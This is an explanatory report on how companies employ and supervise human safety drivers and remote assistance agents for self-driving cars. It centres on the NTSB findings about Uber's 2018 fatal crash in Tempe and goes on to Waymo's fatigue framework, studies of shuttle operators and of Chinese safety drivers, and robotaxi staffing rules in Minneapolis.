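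Uber moved to a single operator per car in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber said it made the change because a new tablet had made it easier to record events, so one person could do both jobs, and because it could then put more cars on the road.

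Vasquez doubted that the technology explained the decision. She told investigators that the change coincided with the arrival of a new chief executive and "seemed to be more a policy decision" (The Verge, 2019). Business Insider reports that the change let Uber log twice as many miles with the same number of operators. In a separate investigation, Business Insider describes pressure on the division's teams to move fast, claim progress and please the new chief executive.

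None of these accounts gives lower costs as the motive, but using one operator instead of two could either save money or add miles. At $24 an hour per operator, the change cut wages for each hour of driving from $48 to $24. By its own account, Uber used the difference to drive more miles.

A shortage of operators probably did not force Uber's decision to put only one in each car. If all 254 operators in Tempe worked 40 hours a week, they supplied about 10,000 hours. Their shifts covered roughly 150 hours of the week, so staffing all 40 cars during those hours would have taken 6,000 operator hours with one person per car and 12,000 with two. Uber had almost enough staff for two people per car at the time of the crash. This estimate ignores briefings, breaks and training, and staffing may have been different the previous autumn.

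The pressure for miles resembles the multitask problem, in which people neglect what nobody measures, but here it affected managers rather than operators. Uber paid operators by the hour, so they had no financial reason to drive farther. Managers could point to rising mileage as progress but had no comparable figure for how well operators were watching the road.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second person from the car removed a layer of protection. That person could have noticed a hazard the driver missed, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining driver had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Extra tasks encouraged complacency in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, although the task Uber added was small.

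### Cameras that nobody watched

Uber prohibited operators from using phones while driving and put up posters about the ban beside their lounge. Under its disciplinary policy, any physical use of a phone while operating a test car would lead to dismissal. The company told investigators that managers checked random recordings from the operator-facing cameras, but it kept no record of how often. It said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation.

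Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The 18 cases don't establish how common phone use was, because the number of recordings managers reviewed is unknown. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

Moving from two operators to one probably made violations even harder to discover. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A second operator in the next seat was the colleague most likely to see someone using a phone. Without one, managers would have received fewer reports and had fewer reasons to check the recordings.

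Uber retrained half of the people it caught, which halved the rate at which it dismissed shirkers. Under the no-shirking condition, this doubles the wage premium it would have needed to deter them. The premium would double again if the chance of being caught also halved when the second operator left, but that halving is only an illustration, because nobody measured how much the chance fell.

Retraining may still have been the better policy in some cases, since fear of dismissal discourages people from reporting problems, but it cannot have made the threat of dismissal more convincing.

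### A manager's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the head of the self-driving division and six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that he called the software dangerous and wrote that operators lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. He said the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he said these accidents happened nearly every other day and proposed putting a second person back in each car.

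Uber recorded fewer accidents than Miller described. Its records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, apart from the fatal one, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have counted minor damage, or accidents while operators were driving manually, which the list excludes. His figure also described a recent period, and the accident rate could have risen. The records therefore do not show whether his figure was right. Uber did catch nine operators using phones and retrained them, which is consistent with his concern about operators who kept their jobs.

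Business Insider reports that a safety driver also objected, emailing the head of the division with concerns about the move to one operator. Uber's managers therefore knew that some of their staff considered the arrangement unsafe.

### The crash

On the day of the crash Vasquez started work at 7.30 p.m. Records from a streaming service show that her personal phone began playing a television programme at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before she drove onto a public road. She was on her second lap of the loop when the car approached Herzberg.

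The table combines the car's data with the recording of Vasquez. Times are in seconds before the impact.

| Time | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and does not predict a collision | Looking down |
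| 1.2 | Software recognises the danger and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

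Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The operator was therefore the only protection against a software error.

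In such an emergency, Uber expected operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. This encouraged operators to wait for strong evidence of danger before intervening, which leaves less time to act when the danger is real.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and Herzberg was then within the area that drivers normally scan. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. In his account of the crash, the human factors expert Marc Green criticises the Tempe police for relying on data from ordinary drivers, because people who supervise an automated car respond more slowly. About two seconds might therefore have been too short for some operators, even if they were looking at the road.

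### Where the operator looked

The five seconds before the crash were typical of the trip. Vasquez spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on the public road (34 per cent) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. It happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

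Tempe police counted more than 200 downward glances in the final 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Vasquez told the NTSB that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes, so the recording task that Uber had transferred to her from the second operator did not directly distract her.

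The vigilance decrement does not explain this behaviour well, because Vasquez was inattentive from early in the drive. Her longest glance came about 15 minutes after she reached the public road, and she had looked towards the console several times before getting there. She was less than two and a half hours into her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue. The long night shifts may have made the job harder, but they do not seem to have caused this crash.

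Complacency is a better explanation, and the NTSB called the prolonged distraction a typical effect of it. But the agency also described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate, and starting a television programme before a drive is a different kind of failure from missing a blip on a radar screen. People can choose to leave a phone in a bag, even though they cannot keep their attention from drifting for ten hours by choice. Incentives should therefore influence this behaviour more than they influence the lapses that psychologists usually measure, provided that the worker expects someone to notice.

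### The NTSB's conclusions

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risks.
- Uber did not supervise its operators effectively.
- Uber lacked adequate ways to deal with complacency.
- Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed the road away from a crosswalk.
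- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failings to a poor safety culture. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

The investigators ruled out several other explanations, including lack of driving experience and ignorance of how the system worked, so poor training is a less likely cause here than in the petrochemical plants. Vasquez had agreed in writing to follow Uber's policies, although Uber did not ask operators to sign the phone rule separately.

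### Two people in the car again

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh. It renamed its operators "mission specialists" and changed much of the job.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Duties in the driver's seat | Watch the road and the system, take over, record events | Watch the road and take over |
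| Time limits | 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 hours |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | Live camera monitoring that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Emergency braking | Delayed by one second, with Volvo's system off | No delay, with Volvo's system on |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

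The second specialist records events and watches the road. If the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, the camera system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Uber said it used these reports for coaching. It also introduced at least 30 hours of new training, medical examinations and a procedure that lets any employee ask for testing to stop.

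The new time limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Vasquez had been driving for less than an hour. The camera system would probably have had a better chance of preventing it, because it would have reacted to her 26.5-second glance more than 23 minutes before the impact, and to many other glances before and after that one. A second person could also have seen what she was doing, or seen Herzberg.

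Better braking might have saved Herzberg without any change in the operator's behaviour. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software also avoided the collision. Both companies had an interest in these results, but when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, ran a similar scenario with a dummy on a closed course, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

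Uber made all these changes at once and then tested on a short, slow route, so we cannot tell from its later record which of them improved attention. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the live monitoring "begin to address" the failures of oversight. None of the changes the NTSB describes was a pay rise, although Uber's internal review recommended measuring operators' performance in a way that rewarded safety and attentiveness.

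### The criminal case

Police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. In March 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and Smart Cities Dive reports that she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she agreed to plead guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment.

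The case for blaming her is straightforward. She knew the rule against phones, and she would probably have had time to brake if she had followed it. Her main responsibility at Uber was to watch for this kind of error. Many of her colleagues worked under the same conditions, and there is no evidence that most of them watched television while driving.

Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB drew the wrong conclusion from its own evidence. The agency recognised that people inevitably become less vigilant after dozens of uneventful trips, yet it named Vasquez as the probable cause and listed Uber only as a contributor. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it implies that the fault lies in the operator's mind. In his view, Uber made a predictable problem worse by removing the second operator and did nothing to compensate.

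His argument is stronger as a criticism of how Uber designed the job than as a defence of Vasquez. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it knew that some would stop watching and should have expected a crash eventually, even if it could not know which operator would be involved. But a general tendency to lose vigilance does not explain why a particular person started a television programme.

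The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. A criminal court had to decide whether one person had broken the law. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, regulators and the states, and none of them could have prevented the next crash by punishing Vasquez. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, accepted some responsibility at a staff meeting, repeatedly telling employees that the company had "screwed up".

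Vasquez had strong incentives to stay vigilant, because a lapse could kill someone, lose her the job and lead to a prosecution that put her liberty at risk. But after 73 loops without a serious crash, an operator might have believed that she would never need to prevent one.

### Whether good pay and direct employment were enough

The crash shows that good pay and direct employment do not guarantee that an operator stays attentive. It does not show that they had no effect, because there was no comparison group of similar operators who earned less or worked for a contractor, and such a group might have used their phones more often. The case is also famous because it ended in a death, and one failure cannot be used to estimate how many operators stayed attentive for the same wage.

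The wage of $24 an hour may not have been an efficiency wage for every operator, but Vasquez had left her previous job to find full-time work, which suggests that losing this one would have hurt her. However, Uber seldom checked for shirking, so the case is compatible with the view that higher pay works when supervision is good.

Direct employment did not provide much security either. Uber closed the Tempe centre in May 2018 and dismissed its operators on 1 June, including those uninvolved in the crash. Even without the crash, their jobs were uncertain, because they were helping to develop a car that would not need them. The case is therefore better evidence about direct employees on temporary projects than about those in permanent posts.

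The bonus is even weaker evidence. Uber awarded it for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and an operator could earn it without anybody checking whether she watched the road. Vasquez won it and later looked at her phone, but this does not show that bonuses fail to improve attention. Uber already had the recordings it needed to reward attention directly.

The evidence on role design is better because investigators could trace how particular features of the job left an inattentive operator undetected and a software error uncorrected, but it still comes from one crash. Some of the 18 operators whom Uber caught using phones may have had a colleague beside them at the time, since about half of the period in which it caught them was before the change to one operator. This complicates the case for a second person, who may do less to prevent distraction than to make sure that someone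 reports it.

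## How other companies employ safety drivers in self-driving cars

About five years before the Tempe crash, Google filmed its own employees failing at a similar job. In 2012 and 2013, it invited staff who had not worked on its self-driving cars to try them on freeways. An early version of the system kept the car in its lane, and the person behind the wheel had to watch it constantly and take over when necessary. Google gave them two hours of training and told them the system was experimental. They knew the company was monitoring them.

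The footage showed some participants using personal devices extensively, taking their hands off the wheel for long periods, and even sleeping. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that by the end of the programme every participant had clearly stopped paying attention at some point. Participants behaved incautiously in 11 per cent of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes. This difference appeared within two weeks.

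The two percentages exaggerate the effect of time, because a longer session gives people more chances to do something careless. At a constant risk per minute, the long sessions would have to be about nine times as long as the short ones to produce this gap, for example 90 minutes against 10. Few freeway trips are that long, so people probably did become more careless as a drive went on, but by less than the sixfold difference suggests.

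Direct employment at a wealthy company did not keep these people attentive. But supervising a car was not their main job, and they may not have expected a lapse to have any consequences for them.

The trial was one reason Google gave up on cars that need a human supervisor and pursued full automation. Its self-driving project later became Waymo, which sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel and so has a commercial interest in arguing that people supervise automation badly. But the footage fits what psychologists had already found in the laboratory.

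### Waymo's framework for managing fatigue

Waymo still needs people behind the wheel when it tests new software and hardware or maps new areas. It calls them autonomous specialists. Outside firms, which Waymo calls transportation partners, employ them, ensure they are trained and decide their shifts, but Waymo designs much of the job.

In 2022 Waymo published a framework of 20 measures to keep safety drivers alert. Francesca Favaro, the framework's lead author, said in Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* that cameras can help but technology alone is not the solution. The framework covers sleepiness and fatigue from monotonous work, but mentions deliberate distraction, such as watching television on a phone, only in passing. Much of it is recommendations for employers, so it does not establish what Waymo's contractors actually do.

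To prevent fatigue, employers train new drivers to recognise its signs. New drivers also work alongside a second specialist and must pass an assessment before they supervise a car alone. When shifts have to change, employers should move them later rather than earlier, for example by two hours a day, because people sleep better that way. Drivers can take extra breaks whenever they feel tired, and supervisors can suggest a break to a driver who hasn't noticed their own tiredness.

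The framework monitors fatigue in several ways. When drivers begin or resume supervising a car, they fill in a short survey that asks how sleepy they have felt in the past five minutes, on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). A camera in the car tracks their eyes and head, and trained staff watch live video remotely and rate each driver's drowsiness on five levels.

The car also gives drivers small tasks. If a driver has not interacted with it for a while, a recorded voice may ask about driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Drivers can ignore these prompts when they need to focus on the road. Drivers who have recently missed prompts or answered slowly may receive them more often.

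The table shows what should happen when one of these methods detects a problem.

| Sign of fatigue | First response | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reports a sleepiness of 6 or more | Driver considers a break, then fills in the survey again | Supervisor offers support or moves the driver to other work |
| Camera detects drowsiness | Car sounds a tone, vibrates the seat or flashes a light, and several raters check the video | Supervisor calls, suggests a break, or sends someone to collect the driver and car |
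| A rater notices severe drowsiness during a routine check | Supervisor acts immediately | Other raters check the rating |
| Driver misses a prompt | Car gives another prompt | Support staff call, watch the video or have the car pull over |

A driver who is repeatedly tired may get a different schedule or more training. If that fails, the employer can suspend the driver from supervising self-driving cars.

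Waymo does not want employers to use the sleepiness survey to judge performance, because drivers would then have a reason to claim that they were alert. A bonus for low sleepiness scores would also reward drivers for hiding fatigue. Its framework suggests giving tired drivers useful work off the road, so that they feel appreciated for speaking up. This should work better if the off-road work pays the same. An hourly worker who expects to lose the rest of a shift, or eventually the job, has a reason to report a lower score.

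The remote raters also have a vigilance problem, because most of the drivers they watch are awake. Waymo's framework mixes videos that the camera system has flagged with routine ones and does not tell raters which are which. This is meant to stop raters from assuming that a flagged driver must be drowsy. The mix should also show raters more drowsy drivers than a random selection would, which may help them notice the signs.

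The button-pressing prompts resemble the interruptions that helped participants in some early vigilance experiments. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits in earlier studies were short-lived, which is why the car repeats the prompts. Unlike the threat images shown to airport screeners, the prompts don't test whether people notice the problems they are supposed to catch. A driver who answers quickly is awake, but may still fail to notice that the car has misjudged a cyclist. The prompts could even encourage complacency because they add a task, although pressing one button is a small burden.

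Waymo does not rely on a second person in the car to detect fatigue, whereas Uber went back to two people after its crash. In discussions with its drivers, Waymo found several problems with pairs:

- The second person sits to one side and cannot see the driver's face clearly.
- Drivers are reluctant to admit that they are tired in front of a colleague, or to report a colleague they like.
- Drivers time their breaks to suit each other instead of taking them when they need them.
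- Each driver feels less responsible for noticing their own fatigue, because they expect the other person to mention it.

These findings may help explain why Uber caught some operators using phones when it still put two people in each car. However, they come from conversations and observations, and Waymo does not give figures comparing pairs with single drivers. One driver per car is also cheaper. A second person might still help by spotting pedestrians, even if they often miss signs of drowsiness.

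The framework also gives reason to doubt a common industry guideline that drivers of more advanced prototypes may need less specialised training. A more advanced car makes fewer mistakes and gives the driver less to do, so the risk of fatigue and complacency may increase just as companies start to relax their requirements.

Waymo provides little evidence that the framework works. It says that more than ten years of testing have shown the approach to be useful, but it does not report how often drivers became drowsy, missed a hazard or crashed with and without these measures. Favaro and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate several of the methods for people who supervise advanced automation. The only detailed figures on drivers' behaviour come from the Google trial, which predates the framework.

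### Shuttle operators in Sweden

Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight operators of a shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles travelled at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. The operators were experienced bus drivers who watched the road, took over when necessary and looked after passengers. They spent 60 per cent of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving an ordinary bus or tram.

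In May 2021 the researchers recorded each operator during an hour near the start of an afternoon shift and another near the end. Operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes on the nine-point scale that Waymo's framework also uses. Their ratings rose by about one point over each hour but never exceeded 7, and their blinks became longer, another sign of sleepiness. Their blinks were slightly longer in the later hour than in the earlier one, but their sleepiness ratings were not significantly higher. Fatigue seems to have built up during each drive and mostly eased between drives, which supports taking frequent breaks.

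The operators were mostly awake, but they often did not look where they should have. The researchers had decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at six places on the route. Operators failed to look left in 21 per cent of the cases where they needed to, right in 38 per cent and behind in 58 per cent. They spent 3 per cent of their time looking at a phone, rising to about 10 per cent while at one bus stop.

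Sleepiness is unlikely to explain the missed glances, because operators divided their attention in almost the same way in both hours. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have trusted the shuttle too much, since most had worked with it for over a year. The operators may also have seen some hazards with their peripheral vision, which the eye-tracking glasses could not detect. The study did not record the same people driving a bus on the same route, so some of these habits may be unrelated to automation.

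In a second study, the operators wore activity trackers and kept daily records for two months in 2023. They had slept less than six hours before 27 per cent of their shifts, yet only about 1 per cent of the sleepiness ratings they gave before and after work were 7 or higher.

These operators had much of what good role design should provide. They alternated between two kinds of work, could take short breaks when they needed them, and had an employer that took fatigue seriously. The company had also chosen them for their health and dedication. The researchers therefore call their results a best-case scenario and doubt that operators would receive the same treatment if the service expanded to a whole city. Even so, the job design kept operators awake but did not ensure that they checked their surroundings. Outside the recorded sessions, operators had not stopped shuttles from running red lights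 and hitting obstacles.

### Safety drivers in China

For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. They asked how the drivers felt about their pay and status, which the Swedish study did not cover. Twenty-four of the drivers were men, most had previously driven taxis or worked for driving apps, and only a few had a university degree.

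Almost all of the Chinese drivers said that supervising a self-driving car took more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention declined during a drive, and some said that it improved. Google saw the opposite on its recordings. The difference could be because the Chinese drivers usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets, in cars that still made frequent mistakes. Many also feared for their own safety, including one who told the researchers that he prayed every morning to come home safely.

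But these are the drivers' own accounts, and a safety driver has good reasons not to admit to inattention. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have held back, although the drivers did say that concentrating for long periods exhausted them. The Google trial also shows why recordings are more informative than interviews.

The drivers complained more about the job's lack of prospects than about dull roads. One said that nobody could learn anything by staring at the car all day. Many companies taught them little about how the technology worked, and some drivers felt ignored when engineers did not fix the faults they reported. The drivers also expected their jobs to disappear once the cars could operate without them. Contact with engineers made the work more rewarding, and several drivers hoped to become engineers. Having drivers help diagnose faults might therefore make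 the job more interesting and give them a reason to look for small errors, although the study did not measure this.

Pay was modest but stable. One driver said the salary was not high, but the insurance and housing benefits made the job much better than working for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. For someone with few other options, even a modest wage can work as an efficiency wage. Drivers' expectation that the job would soon end should weaken that effect.

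Participants often mentioned fear of blame. Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible even when the software had caused a violation. Companies sometimes paid compensation but could not restore the points drivers lost on their licences. Eight participants said their employer would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds considered their company's rules on responsibility unfair. One company also held experienced drivers responsible for accidents their trainees caused.

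Some drivers felt they would be blamed whatever they did. If they took over just before a crash, the company could say they had helped cause it, and if they didn't, it could say they had neglected their duty. Punishing drivers for every accident still gives them a reason to pay attention when attention can prevent the accident, but punishing them for accidents nobody could have prevented weakens that incentive, as it did for the attentive workers in the no-shirking model.

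Blame and company policy also affect when drivers decide to take over. Some companies told drivers to wait longer so that engineers could see what the car would do, while others told them to intervene at the first sign of trouble. Drivers mostly followed these instructions when the risk was low. In an emergency, they ignored the instructions, and 21 of the 26 drivers preferred to take control even if the car might be making the right decision. The number of takeovers would therefore be a poor basis for a bonus, because it depends on company policy and the driver's caution as well as attention.

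### Pay and employers in the United States

American safety drivers earn more than the minimum wage, but the evidence on their pay comes mainly from job advertisements. Staffing agencies advertised these jobs at around $20 an hour in 2018, when Uber paid the operators it employed directly about $24. By 2026 advertisements offered about $29. Prices rose by roughly 30 per cent over that period, so inflation accounts for most of the increase.

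An advertisement does not show how long people stay, what benefits they receive or how closely anyone supervises them. The gap between the agency rate and Uber's rate in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that agency drivers had worse jobs, and no evidence that they were less attentive.

No published study appears to have compared the attention of agency and directly employed safety drivers. The eight operators in the Swedish study all had the same employer, and the Chinese study did not report results by contract type. Any claim that direct employment makes safety drivers more attentive therefore has to rely on the studies of factories, chemical plants and Spanish workers, which measured injuries rather than attention.

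Companies could fairly easily test whether contract status affects drivers' vigilance, because many already have cameras that detect when a driver looks away or closes their eyes. A company that moved its drivers from an agency onto its own payroll in one city before another could compare the number of camera alerts per hour in the two cities. It would have to keep the cars, routes, shifts and pay the same.

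Unlike the drivers described so far, Tesla's in-car monitors sat in the front passenger seat when the company opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. They could make the car stop or pull over, but could not steer it in the normal way. Tesla later moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used highways, and in January 2026 it began to carry some passengers in Austin with no monitor in the car. The monitors' pay is poorly documented.

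Paying attention is less useful for a monitor in the passenger seat than for a driver, because the monitor can only stop the car. Stopping helps if the car is about to enter a junction at the wrong moment, but not if the safe response is to swerve or accelerate. Higher pay could not make up for the missing controls. Monitors may also infer from where they sit that the company does not expect them to intervene often.

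### Laws that require a person in the car

California allows a manufacturer to use employees, contractors or other people it designates as test drivers for its self-driving cars, and the same rules apply to all of them. A test driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take control immediately. The state requires companies to train test drivers and sets standards for their driving records. A company needs a separate permit to test without a driver.

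The District of Columbia allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a safety driver behind the wheel. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a bill that would introduce driverless testing, followed by a limited passenger service.

In September 2026 four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed an ordinance that would make the safety driver's job permanent by requiring a licensed driver in every robotaxi. No other American city had proposed such a rule. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that this safety monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator and earn at least the minimum wage. FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* instead describes the pay requirement as the minimum rates in the city's laws on ride-hailing drivers.

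Supporters wanted to protect jobs as well as passengers. Robin Wonsley, one of the council members behind the ordinance, said it would protect nearly 10,000 drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft and keep their competition with robotaxis fair, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. Supporters also argued that a driverless car has nobody to step in during an emergency. Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco during a 2025 power cut and passed stopped school buses in other cities.

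Waymo called the ordinance "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". The company began testing in the area in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with people behind the wheel, but planned to carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that Waymo also pointed to the benefits for people who cannot drive.

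A rough calculation supports Waymo's point about the cost. The company has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 rides a week, or about 125 rides per car. If each car is in service for 100 hours a week, a monitor who earns $16 an hour, close to the city's minimum wage, would add about $13 to the cost of each ride. Waymo's rides already tend to cost more than comparable trips with Uber or Lyft. The company could still operate legally, but it would have to pay for drivers as well as the technology meant to replace them.

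The safety argument for monitors is weaker than the argument about jobs. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash less often than cars with human drivers. A monitor would therefore spend whole shifts waiting for a very rare error, which is when people are most likely to stop watching. A monitor might still be useful when a car gets stuck in a power cut, because anyone would notice the car had stopped and have time to act. But to prevent a car from passing a school bus, the monitor would already have to be watching the road.

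The reported terms of the ordinance cover the monitor's licence, seat and pay, but not breaks, cameras or limits on driving time, which would do more to keep a monitor attentive. A minimum wage also gives monitors little reason to fear dismissal. Waymo or its contractors could pay more, but a company that regarded the monitors as unnecessary would have little incentive to do so.

The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October. According to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day, calling it a "back-door ban" and stressing how much driverless cars could help disabled people. On 15 October the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, but an override needed nine votes. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports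 that supporters promised to try again. The same week, the council in neighbouring St Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

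## Remote assistance workers for robotaxis

Waymo's driverless cars get help from people the company calls remote assistance agents, who work in offices, sometimes on another continent. Unlike a safety driver, an agent doesn't have to watch the road continuously. The agent waits for a request from a car, responds to it, and then takes the next one, which may come from a different car in a different city.

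This arrangement largely avoids the vigilance decrement, because agents don't have to notice rare events themselves. But it works only for problems the software detects. Uber's software did not predict the collision in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote agent could not have helped.

Much of the public information about the job comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions to seven companies. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied with details of their agents' training and duties, but refused to say how often their vehicles request remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

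### From question to answer

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a pool of agents. The system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle before returning to the pool. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

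The software drives the car throughout, and it resolves most of its requests for help before an agent answers. It can also reject or delay an agent's suggestion, for example because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a wrong answer that a remote agent gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The empty car had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and it sent the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, four of them before the agent replied, but there was no crash.

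Waymo presents the software's ability to reject advice as a safeguard, but here the software had stopped correctly and then followed a wrong answer. The safeguard should work best when the car's sensors can detect that a suggestion is dangerous, as with the cyclist. When the software requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake. The agent may have misread the images, hurried, or been influenced by the drivers who ignored the bus. The prevalence effect could also have contributed if the right answer to this question is usually "No", but Waymo has not disclosed how often that is the case.

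### Guidance and remote driving

Remote assistants only give the software information or advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link. The remote driver has to watch the road continuously, like a safety driver, and even a short delay in the video can be dangerous.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained American agents move a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that nobody has used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort. The table compares four of the companies that replied to Markey.

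| Company | Where agents work | Shifts and breaks | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Typically 9 hours; agents can log out when tired | Only the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and lunch | None |
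| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks | None |

These breaks are less frequent than those of airport screeners, but agents also get pauses between requests. Aurora's 12-hour shifts seem the most likely to cause fatigue, although its agents have three or four days off a week. Waymo's agents can stop easily because the system passes their work to someone else when they log out, whereas a tired safety driver has to find somewhere to park first.

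### How many cars each agent supports

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes almost 300 people if each works 40 hours a week, so the workforce must be several times larger than the number on duty.

About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The US agents include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing. For example, the NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

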